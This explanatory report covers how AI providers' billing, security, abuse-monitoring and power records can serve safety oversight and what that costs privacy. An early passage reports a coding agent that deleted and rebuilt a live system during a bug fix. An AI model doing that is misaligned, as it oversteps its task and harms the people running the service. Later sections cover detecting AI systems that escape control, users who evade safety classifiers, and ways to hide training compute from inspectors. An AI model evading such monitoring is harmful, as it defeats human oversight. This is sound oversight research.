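# Dual-Use Telemetry and the Conflict Between Oversight Logging and Privacy

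## What AI systems record and why reuse is disputed

Telemetry is the records a computer system automatically produces about its own operation and use. Companies that sell access to AI models keep a lot of it because they need to bill customers, detect intruders, find faults and account for the electricity their data centres use. Researchers and policy writers have proposed also using these records for AI safety oversight. Telemetry is "dual-use" in this sense when a company collects it for one purpose and it could also serve another. People disagree about when such reuse is justified and how much it reduces the privacy of those whose work passes through the service.

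Safety oversight means watching for people seriously misusing an AI system, such as by getting its help with a cyberattack, and for harmful behaviour by the system itself. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of such behaviour from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, working on a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt the live system it was supposed to repair. The service went down for 13 hours.

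Engineers sort telemetry into logs, metrics and traces. *Signals*, a page from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains shared formats for such data, defines a log as a recording of an event, a metric as a measurement taken while the system runs, and a trace as the path of a request through an application. *OpenAI's Telemetry*, a post on the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, gives an example of a trace for a question about the week's news in quantum computing. The system splits the question into two web searches, drops duplicate sources, ranks the rest and composes an answer. A log from the same service might record which content filter a conversation triggered, and a metric might give the share of time the service's chips were busy.

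### One request, four records

In this invented example, Dana is a security engineer at Larkfield, a company that sells appointment software to medical clinics. At 23:42 on Tuesday, November 3, 2026, Dana sends a prompt to an AI provider through its application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The prompt contains the source code of Larkfield's login page and part of a server log that includes two patients' names and appointment times. Dana asks the model why visitors can get past the login check and requests a short program that proves they can. The model supplies both, though a thief who had stolen Larkfield's code could have sent the same prompt.

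The request leaves marks in four places:

| Record | What Dana's request leaves there | Who holds it | Customer content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing record | Larkfield's account, project, user ID and API key ID; model name; 5,200 tokens in, 1,400 out; about $0.05 | AI provider; Larkfield can see totals | No |
| Security log | 23:42:07; API key ID; network address; device software; connection fingerprint | AI provider; Larkfield can draw a copy | No |
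| Abuse-monitoring log | The whole prompt and reply, patients' names included; an automatic score of 0.71 for "cyber misuse" | AI provider | Yes |
| Power record | Rack 14, 23:40 to 23:45: average draw 96 kilowatts, chips 81% busy | Cloud host | No |

The values are made up. The billing, security and abuse-monitoring fields follow what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own systems.

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. OpenAI's *Usage*, the reference page for its usage reports, lists totals per time slot for tokens in and out, requests and cost, with optional breakdowns by model, project, user and API key (the secret code that identifies a customer's software). A total describes Dana's request exactly if it was the only one under that key in the slot, but her request can't be picked out if Larkfield's software sent another 4,000. But the provider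 has to count each request before adding them up, so it must hold a more detailed record, at least briefly.

A security log records who acted and from where. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, the company's log for business customers identifies the user or API key behind an action, along with the time, network address and device software. Anthropic keeps the entries for six years, and ordinary recording starts only when the customer first switches the feature on. An incident notice from OpenAI shows that its audit log can also hold fingerprints of the way a device opens an encrypted connection. According to the same notice, OpenAI could not restore the details of who had acted for a range of events, including the creation of API keys, so such logs may be incomplete as evidence. These logs centre on sign-ins, files, keys and settings. They do not necessarily have an entry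 for every model call, but Dana's call is assumed to have one.

The abuse-monitoring log is the only one of the four that contains what Dana wrote. OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers (programs that score text for signs of misuse) for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to protect the service or others. Approved customers can arrange zero data retention (ZDR), an option that became contentious in 2026. Under ZDR, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing a request, with stated exceptions.

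The power record contains nothing about Dana. Meters measure how much power equipment uses over an interval, and providers commonly run many customers' requests on the same chips at once. To connect the reading for rack 14 with Larkfield, someone would also need records of which jobs ran on which machine.

### Content and metadata

Customer content means the prompts, files and outputs that pass through an AI service. Metadata is other data about a request, such as its account, time, size, network address and price. Industry practice treats the two differently. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for recording a call to a model, recommends recording token counts but leaves out prompts and replies unless the software's owner opts in. It warns that prompts and replies are likely to contain personal information. OpenAI's data-residency terms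 make a similar distinction. A customer can have its content stored in Europe, but this promise does not cover "system data" such as billing information and usage statistics.

The line between content and metadata is less clear than the terms suggest. OpenAI describes a classifier's output as metadata derived from content, yet a reader who sees a high score for cyber misuse can tell roughly what Dana asked. OpenAI also counts a "structured output schema" as system data. A developer uses this template to name the fields that an answer must fill, and a field for "HIV status" reveals a good deal about the application behind it. File names pose the same difficulty. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has left file names and titles out of activity entries about files, project documents and artifacts, including entries recorded before that date.

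Metadata can be revealing even when it contains none of the text. *OpenAI's Telemetry* analyzes a month of its author's exported personal ChatGPT history, which contained 495 messages on 29 separate days, in 105 sessions. Half the sessions were shorter than about 12 minutes, and a tenth were longer than two hours. Times and lengths alone are enough to compile this kind of activity diary. Network addresses can also show where someone was. If Dana's late requests had come from a cancer hospital's guest network nine nights in a row, anyone with the security log could guess that Dana or someone close to Dana was ill, even though Dana had told nobody at work.

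Logs can still reveal sensitive information after names are removed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cite a warning from Chan and colleagues that even if an AI agent's identifier reveals nothing about a user, timestamps and details of the agent's actions could help an outsider identify that user. Metadata can also reveal company secrets. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, lists machine names and the layout of internal systems among the sensitive information in ordinary logs, along with user IDs and network addresses.

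### Who holds the records

Five parties matter here. Dana is the user, and Larkfield is the business customer that has the contract and pays the bill. The AI provider runs the model and holds the billing record, the security log and the abuse-monitoring log. The cloud host, which for some providers is the provider itself, owns the data centre and holds the power record. The regulator, either a data protection authority or a body that supervises AI, holds none of these four records and has to ask, order or legislate to see them. Larkfield may also keep its own trace in the OpenTelemetry format, with or without the text.

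The two patients belong to none of these groups. They gave their names to a clinic and have probably never heard of the AI provider, but they appear in its abuse-monitoring log.

Cloud hosts have attracted policy interest because so much computation runs through so few companies. Heim and colleagues argue that these companies can keep records and enforce rules for regulators, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applies that argument to models in everyday use. A training run is one long job for a large, known customer, while everyday use consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Ansari observes that monitoring each query directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

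### Why people disagree about reuse

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. This rule is called purpose limitation. A new purpose is not automatically incompatible, and the law has tests for deciding whether it is.

The same regulation's data minimization principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. To bill Larkfield, the provider needs the token count but not the patients' names.

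Function creep is the spread of a system or data set to uses beyond its original purpose, especially without a new public decision. The term describes a pattern, not a legal rule. It can happen through steps that each look small to the people taking them. For example, a provider might keep the security log to catch stolen API keys, later search it for suspicious customers, and years after that use it to answer Larkfield's managers when they ask who works at night.

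Supporters of reuse point out that the records already exist, and that a regulator who wanted similar information would otherwise have to build a new collection system, which would also intrude on people. They also argue that some harm is visible only to the provider. If forty accounts each ask for one harmless-looking piece of an attack program, only the provider can see all forty requests together. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners about how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They found that outsiders cannot access many of the most informative traces, including model telemetry and internal API logs. They rate the feasibility of detecting an AI system that copies itself across infrastructure as low with public sources and high with regulatory access. They add that the cloud companies and API vendors that can see such traces are not the organisations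 now watching for these risks.

Opponents answer that people shared the data on particular terms. Larkfield sent its source code to get a reply it paid for, perhaps under a contract that barred any other use of the code. Storing such material also attracts other parties who want it. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a test of eight techniques for keeping private material out of prompts, describes developers routinely sending proprietary code and details that identify users, and occasionally passwords or other credentials. If a provider logs a prompt for debugging, it may later have to produce it in response to legal process, and thieves could steal it. Deleting the prompt beforehand prevents both.

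Neither argument is quite as strong as it sounds. Reuse often produces new information about a person, even when "no new collection" is accurate about the fields recorded. The API key ID appears in both the billing record and the security log, and anyone who uses it to join them gets a history of when and from where Dana worked, and possibly how much, which neither record gives alone. Keeping a record for longer than billing requires is also a new intrusion, even if nobody adds a field. The objection about broken terms hardly applies to the abuse-monitoring log, at least while the provider uses it as announced. OpenAI tells customers that this log exists to enforce its usage policies and limit harmful uses, so checking Dana's prompt for signs of an attack fits that purpose. The objection is much stronger against searching billing, security or power records for misuse, and against passing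 the abuse-monitoring log to outsiders.

### Proposals to build oversight on telemetry

The fullest published proposal is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They sorted 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six US universities, and found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes issues in real-world use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion or misinformation. They attribute this partly to limited access, since companies collect exhaustive telemetry but seldom share it with outsiders.

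The proposed remedy draws on trade reporting in financial markets. For high-risk applications, a company would provide a secure interface with three feeds: event logs, traces of system operations, and a description of the model that includes its version, training methods and known limitations. Academics with verified credentials would get samples of limited size. Accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure. Protection from liability would encourage companies to take part.

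The event logs in this scheme would be differentially private, which means that calculated noise hides any one person's contribution. This is a serious safeguard that also limits how the logs can be used. They would suit a study of whether assistants nudge thousands of users toward extreme material, but would be of little use for deciding whether Dana is an engineer or a thief. That would require the deeper access that auditors and regulators get, which intrudes most on privacy.

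*OpenAI's Telemetry* argues more broadly that regulators should look at what companies already measure, because live production figures show which safeguards operate and which risks the company has noticed. It also argues that a company could meet its monitoring duties under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by sharing part of its telemetry through a restricted channel. This is reasonable, but the figures are credible partly because they are internal, and once a regulator judges a company by them, the company has a reason to make them look good.

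Other proposals would require less data, or different data. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that turns telemetry from running AI systems into machine-checkable evidence of compliance, on the grounds that pre-release tests cannot guarantee how an adaptive system will behave later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the materials a company might open to auditors, including system logs and compute accounting records, which show how the company allocated its computing power. The compute records would reveal very little about Dana, but the system logs could reveal a lot, depending on what the company writes into them.

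All of these schemes depend on records produced by the company being overseen or its suppliers. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found that fifteen are already supported by commercial technology, but are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too capable. None was adequate against a highly capable state running its own model.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the secrecy around telemetry to competition and fear of lawsuits. Rao and colleagues found another obstacle in the workshops and literature they reviewed, one that legal protection for companies would not remove. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. Larkfield could waive its own contract but could not consent on behalf of the two patients.

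## What billing and security records reveal about misuse

An AI provider can search its own billing and security records without reading prompts or sharing anything with outsiders. Such a search can show that several accounts are linked or that the use of one account has suddenly changed, but it shows much less about what people are doing with the model.

### What a bill can show

The account named in Dana's billing record is linked to a name, an address and a payment method. OpenAI's services agreement for business customers requires accurate billing details and bases usage fees on OpenAI's own count. The company therefore has a commercial reason to count every request, so billing is probably the most complete of the four records.

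Payment details are the best way to link accounts. If two accounts with different names and email addresses are paid for with the same card, they probably have the same owner, or at least the same payer. People who expect this check can get around it with stolen cards or virtual cards, which are card numbers a bank can issue for a single merchant or purchase.

Token counts and request times show changes in volume. Suppose a customer, Larkfield, uses about 2 million tokens on a working day and 90 million on a Sunday. Larkfield may have launched a product, a faulty program may be repeating the same request, or a thief may have its key. The bill would be the same in all three cases, but the jump in usage gives the provider a reason to contact Larkfield.

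The choice of model is weaker evidence, because it can be misread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a researcher outside the US who used its Claude models for work on highly pathogenic bird flu. All of the exchanges ran on the company's weakest class of models, which on a bill looks like an attempt to save money, but the reason was that the company's safety classifiers block such work on stronger models.

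Billing and sign-in records can also reveal resold accounts. OpenAI's contract forbids customers to resell their accounts, share logins or trade API keys. A resold account may run round the clock, and its request sizes and choice of models may vary erratically, because unrelated people are using it for different tasks. A popular app produces much the same bill, so the pattern only justifies a closer look. Anthropic found one account that was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Sign-in data exposed the relay because its operators had logged in through the same proxies (intermediary machines that hide a user's real network address) as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

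Billing records show when an exchange took place and how long it was, but not what it contained. No billing field would have identified the grant application, and Dana's 5,200 tokens could as easily be a short story as a login page. A cloud host that charges by the chip-hour does not even count the exchanges.

Purpose is even harder to establish from these records, and sometimes the text of the conversations doesn't reveal it either. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. An honest companion app could have an identical bill. According to Anthropic, the instructions to the model also read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. Most of the accounts belonged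 to known proxy networks. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts of that kind, which means a fraudster can be removed without anyone noticing the fraud.

### Sign-ins, keys and administrator actions

Security logs add a record of events. OpenAI's *Audit logs*, the reference page for the log available to business customers, lists events including failed logins, new service accounts (identities for software), changes to staff roles and usage limits, and the deactivation of an IP allowlist, which restricts access to approved network addresses. The log has fields for a user's ID and email address, the network address of a session, and the permissions attached to a new API key.

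The order of events often matters more than any single event. For example, at 03:10 someone might fail six times to sign in as Larkfield's administrator, then succeed from a country where Larkfield has no staff. Within four minutes, the same session turns off the allowlist, raises the usage limit and creates a key with full permissions. Administrators do each of these things in their normal work, but together they look like a hijacked account, and nobody has to read a prompt to notice. A travelling administrator setting up a new product could produce the same records, which Larkfield could explain in one call.

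A stolen API key is harder to notice because the thief never signs in. Anthropic describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took companies' AI keys from their software vendors and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Usage-based billing would have charged the key's rightful owner for this use. New network addresses, odd hours or a jump in volume might have exposed the theft, but the fact that it lasted three weeks suggests that these signs were faint or that nobody was checking for them.

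Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that stolen business credentials are difficult to detect unless the provider can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. The company was arguing for storing customers' activity data, including their prompts. But a provider can check for a new network address or activity at an unusual hour without storing prompts, so the argument for keeping some record is stronger than the argument for keeping the text of prompts.

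Network addresses also help expose coordinated accounts. If 200 supposedly unrelated customers connect from one small block of addresses and start and stop within a minute of one another, one operator probably controls them all. A shared address alone is weak evidence, because everyone in an office or university may have the same one. Careful operators route their traffic through residential proxies, which are relays on ordinary home connections, so that each account appears to belong to a different household.

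### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

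Much of the evidence Anthropic cites is metadata. Anthropic tied the campaigns to the companies through matching network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and showed identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading the load to increase throughput and avoid notice. When a new model was released, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, a shift that billing data would also have captured.

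The prompts also helped reveal the misuse. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which is harmless by itself. Anthropic recognised harvesting because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The company has also built classifiers to detect attempts to draw out the model's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic seems to have relied mostly on metadata to link the accounts and identify their operators, while the prompts showed that the operators were copying the model. Anthropic does not say which evidence it found first.

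Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not disclose which fields it used, but the same technique would presumably identify Dana too.

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. Alibaba's was the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Dividing the published totals shows how differently the operators spread their traffic:

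| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, one episode | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

An alarm set at 500 requests a day would have caught many of Alibaba's accounts but probably few of Moonshot's. Six exchanges a day is light use even for one person with a chatbot, so traffic like that stands out only if the accounts are linked to each other.

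Links of this kind can also lead to the wrong party. Alibaba was using a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, along with virtual cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared infrastructure had led investigators to a proxy service, but they still had to work out which of its customers had sent which requests.

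Anthropic says that it uses metadata to find accounts in proxy networks and then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation. The second step evidently involved reading a good deal of what users had submitted. The September report describes a user who uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether one tracked person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could not have learned that from billing or security records. Metadata narrowed the search, but the people whose prompts were then read still lost their privacy.

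Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. It is hard to say how much of that reduction is due to account records, because some of the company's defences don't need them. For example, Claude now summarizes its reasoning before responding, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training.

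### What zero data retention leaves behind

A provider could promise zero data retention and still keep most of the metadata in these cases. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that promise in terms of prompts and model responses, which are customer content. Billing and usage records are "system data", a category from OpenAI's data-residency terms.

OpenAI defines the category as account data, metadata and usage data that it uses to manage and operate its services and that contain no customer content. Its examples include analytics, support requests and the profiles of people who use the service directly. The ZDR terms make a similar distinction. They remove customer content from the abuse-monitoring log and stop certain features from storing responses, but they don't require OpenAI to delete bills. The services agreement gives customers thirty days to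 dispute an invoice, and both sides need a record to check it against.

If Larkfield had ZDR, its source code and the two patients' names would disappear once the model replied. The token counts, the key ID, and any record of the time and network address in the security log could remain. ZDR therefore protects the patients, who appear only in the text, better than it protects Dana, whose working hours can be read from the metadata.

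Usage records might be kept even after the contract ends. OpenAI's agreement promises to delete customer content within thirty days of termination, with exceptions for legal duties and abusive material, but the clause does not mention usage records. The status of misuse scores is less clear. Because OpenAI classes them as metadata, a rule that excludes "customer content" from a log could remove the prompt but keep its score of 0.71. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, in the trade publication CX Today, sensibly advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts and responses.

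The remaining records are useful for oversight but limited. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies, so companies like Larkfield have to do part of the text monitoring themselves, and a dishonest customer won't do it. Anthropic lists abuse of ZDR among the ways researchers linked to states of concern have evaded its controls.

### Two accounts with the same volume

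Heavy use has many innocent explanations. The Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is itself rather benign and consists of using a model to process and refine existing data. An account doing that can look very much like one harvesting answers for a rival.

In a hypothetical example, a museum uses one account to turn handwritten catalogue cards into database entries. A company uses a second account, along with 39 others, to collect answers for training a competing model.

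| Field | Museum | Harvester |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 6 million | 6 million |
| Requests per day | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Busiest hours | 01:00 to 05:00 | 01:00 to 05:00 |
| Model | The same | The same |
| Accounts paying with this card | 1 | 40 |

The first four rows don't distinguish the two accounts. The card number shows that the second is one of 40 accounts held by a single customer, which uses 240 million tokens a day in total and has split its traffic among them for an unknown reason.

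An agency that runs AI accounts for 40 small museums would also have a 40 in the last row. The provider could distinguish the agency's catalogue cards from the harvester's repeated template by comparing their prompts, but it would have to read both customers' prompts to do so. A less intrusive step is to ask the account holder for proof of identity. Anthropic's systems can do this when they detect signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that fail. The agency would pass easily, but a harvester with a convincing shell company might pass too, and a genuine customer who values anonymity might leave.

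The card also links the accounts only if the harvester is careless enough to reuse it. With 40 virtual cards, the last row would read 1 and 1, and the provider would need another link, such as sign-ins through a proxy that a banned account had used. The number of harmless customers a rule like this flags depends on its error rate and on how rare harvesters are.

### Faults in reused account logs

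Companies design these records to charge customers and protect accounts, and the gaps they tolerate for those purposes can ruin an investigation.

A bill has to include every request, but a monitoring log may hold only a sample. In one of its retention modes, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated safety review. Suppose a provider kept a random 1% of all requests during the Moonshot episode, when the average account sent about 56 in ten days. An account with 56 requests would have a 0.99^56, or about 57%, chance of not appearing in the sample at all. The chance that both members of a given pair of such accounts appear is about 18%, and an investigator needs both to notice that they match. Sampling 1% of accounts instead would keep the full history of each sampled account but miss the other 99%.

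Records can also lack fields where they matter most. The network address is optional in OpenAI's audit log. The log attributes each action to either a sign-in session or an API key, and the details that OpenAI lists for a key are its ID, its type and the user or service account behind it, but not a network address. Large-scale misuse usually runs through keys, because sending 3 million prompts a day requires automation. The history may also start too late. OpenAI records audit events only after a customer activates logging, which the customer can't then turn off, so a company that activates it after a break-in has no earlier audit events for comparison.

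Usage records can't separate people who share a key. If Larkfield's appointment assistant sends 40,000 requests a day under one key, and a receptionist at one clinic starts using it to write 200 scam messages a day, the total rises by half a percent. OpenAI's agreement bars people from sharing login credentials, but it allows customers to build applications for their own users and lets affiliated companies work under one organisation ID. It also makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account. Under those terms, Larkfield would answer for the scam, but the provider still couldn't tell who wrote it, and suspending the key would cut off every clinic.

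Resellers make it even harder to trace a record to a person. Some are legitimate, and OpenAI's contract provides for customers who pay through one, but others exist to hide their customers. Anthropic found a single proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Such networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms, so one company's billing records may cover only part of it.

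According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as if its Kimi model had written them, so the customers did not know they were using Claude. The requests passed through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned enterprise, thought the conversation was with Kimi and included live passwords or keys from several major companies.

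## What energy and hardware records reveal about AI workloads

Billing and security records describe accounts, but data centres also keep records about their machines, and most of these records don't name a customer. Operators meter electricity because it is one of their largest costs, monitor cooling so that equipment doesn't overheat, and count chip-hours (one chip reserved for one hour) because many cloud hosts charge by them.

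Energy and hardware records vary greatly in detail. A sustainability report can give a single figure for a building's energy use over a whole year. The power record for Dana's request is a five-minute average for a whole rack. Nvidia's AI chips have counters for their own power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and the share of time they are busy, and an operator can read these every second without slowing the work.

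### What EU data centres report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centre operators to send figures for the previous calendar year to a European database by May 15 each year. It covers data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, about five racks like the one that handled Dana's request.

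They report total energy use, the energy that reaches the computing equipment, water use, reused waste heat, renewable energy, air temperature settings, server and storage capacity, and network traffic. Dividing total energy by computing energy gives a standard efficiency ratio, so a site that uses 130 gigawatt-hours a year, of which 100 reach the computers, has a ratio of 1.3. Cooling usually accounts for much of the remaining energy. The figures don't show how many AI chips a site has, who its customers are, or how much energy goes to training models rather than to their everyday use.

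EU law also requires operators to publish information about their own data centres, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. The European database shows the public only totals and averages for each member state and for the EU as a whole. It gives an average for a particular type or size of data centre only if the group has at least three sites. The Commission and the member state concerned can see a single site's figures but must keep them confidential, because disclosure could harm the operator's commercial interests.

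More information about individual data centres may soon become public. On September 21, 2026, the Commission proposed a rating scheme that would give each site a sustainability label. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the rules, and that the first labels should appear in 2027. An earlier draft from the European Commission (2026) put the site's name, type, operator and location on the label. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* describes confidentiality and commercial sensitivity as the most notable difficulties with the reporting behind the scheme.

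### From chip-hours to training compute

Chip-hours matter for AI oversight because some laws identify the largest models by how many arithmetic operations their training took. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. From October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, the US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

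Anyone with the host's records can estimate the number of operations:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Suppose one customer uses 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, which comes to about 34.6 million chip-hours. In the 16-bit number format common in training, an H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s). Real training is slower because chips wait for data and for one another. Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that the job achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Meta reported 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 of these chips. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the estimate is:

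16,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 operations

That is almost five times the EU threshold and about half the US one. The host usually has good records of the number of chips and the hours, but it may have to guess the utilisation:

| Utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 37 | 366 |
| 30% | 3.7 × 10^25 | 24 | 244 |
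| 40% | 4.9 × 10^25 | 18 | 183 |
| 50% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 15 | 146 |
| 60% | 7.4 × 10^25 | 12 | 122 |

The estimate triples between the first row and the last, but the 90-day run falls between the two thresholds in every row. For a 180-day run, a single percentage point could move the estimate across the upper threshold, from 9.8 × 10^25 at 40% to 1.01 × 10^26 at 41%. A rule based on such estimates would work well for runs far from the threshold but badly for runs close to it, where a developer has the most reason to dispute the number.

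An analyst can also easily put the wrong utilisation into the formula. The power record for rack 14 lists its chips as 81% busy, but that counter measures the share of time a chip was running any program, even if it ran at only a third of its peak speed. Using 81% for the 90-day run would give just under 10^26 operations, about double the better estimate.

An estimate of computation based on chip-hours can be off by a factor of two if the number format is unknown. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peak speeds for the A100, an older Nvidia chip, of 312 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 624 trillion in an 8-bit one. A bill for chip-hours doesn't show which format the customer used, or whether the customer trained one large model, ran 200 small experiments or left half the chips idle.

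### Why an energy total can't identify training

A data centre's yearly energy total does not show when or how its computers used the energy. A data centre that trained a large model from January to September and then sat nearly idle could report the same 100 gigawatt-hours of computing energy for 2026 as one that answered chatbot requests all year.

An energy total also puts only a loose limit on how much computation took place. The energy that a chip needs for one operation depends on the number format, the voltage, the values it multiplies and where in memory they are stored. An operator can therefore do the work it has declared as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on work it hasn't declared. Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on this hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity:

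hidden share ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + overhead allowance

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. An inspector must accept that each declared operation might have used any amount of energy from r_low to r_high, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The overhead allowance covers uncertainty about fans, idle chips and similar loads. Hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

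Suppose, using invented numbers, that the declared work uses half the machine's capacity and takes between 1.0 and 1.4 picojoules per operation, while hidden work takes 0.8. Ignoring overhead, the operator could hide work that uses a quarter of the machine's capacity (0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.25), and the energy total would still be consistent with the declared work alone.

Measurements on A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, hidden work could equal 1.16 of capacity. The share can exceed 1 because the formula counts capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work may use a faster one. This worst case assumes that the operator can reach every favourable extreme at once, which may be impossible. But Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that matched the declared work's energy use while hiding at least 0.41 of capacity, which is too much for a treaty limit. The upper bound fell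 to 0.059 when they gave the inspector much more power, including the right to rerun the declared work under observed conditions.

### What finer traces can show

Training an AI model and using it (called inference) draw power in different patterns. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes the power profile of training as bursty and high and that of inference as sustained. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Power records averaged over five minutes don't show these swings.

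*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding this cycle in a whole building's electricity supply and tracking it as it speeds up or slows down. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Other researchers have measured single chips. Rahman and Tajdari recorded the chips' own counters during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, and trained a classifier to tell training from the rest. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. They found that training is easiest to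 recognise when the chip updates the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference. The update is limited by memory speed and uses less power than the calculations around it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to check workloads without examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what a chip will do, an inspector records the chip's supply current during that work, and software later raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles the recording.

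| Study | Sensor and readings per second | Tested on | Result for ordinary training | Result for the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Building meter, 20 | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows detected |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters, 1 | Nine chip models | 98.2% of readings classified correctly, with 3% false alarms | 43% detected |
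| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million | One H200 chip | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48 to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current probe, 200,000 | One H200 chip | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected with a complete reference recording |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the studies used different tests and different disguises. The building-meter results come from simulated data, because the researchers had no access to power traces from a real facility. The two probe studies each used a single chip, and Kimpson's workloads all came from one small model with 168 million parameters.

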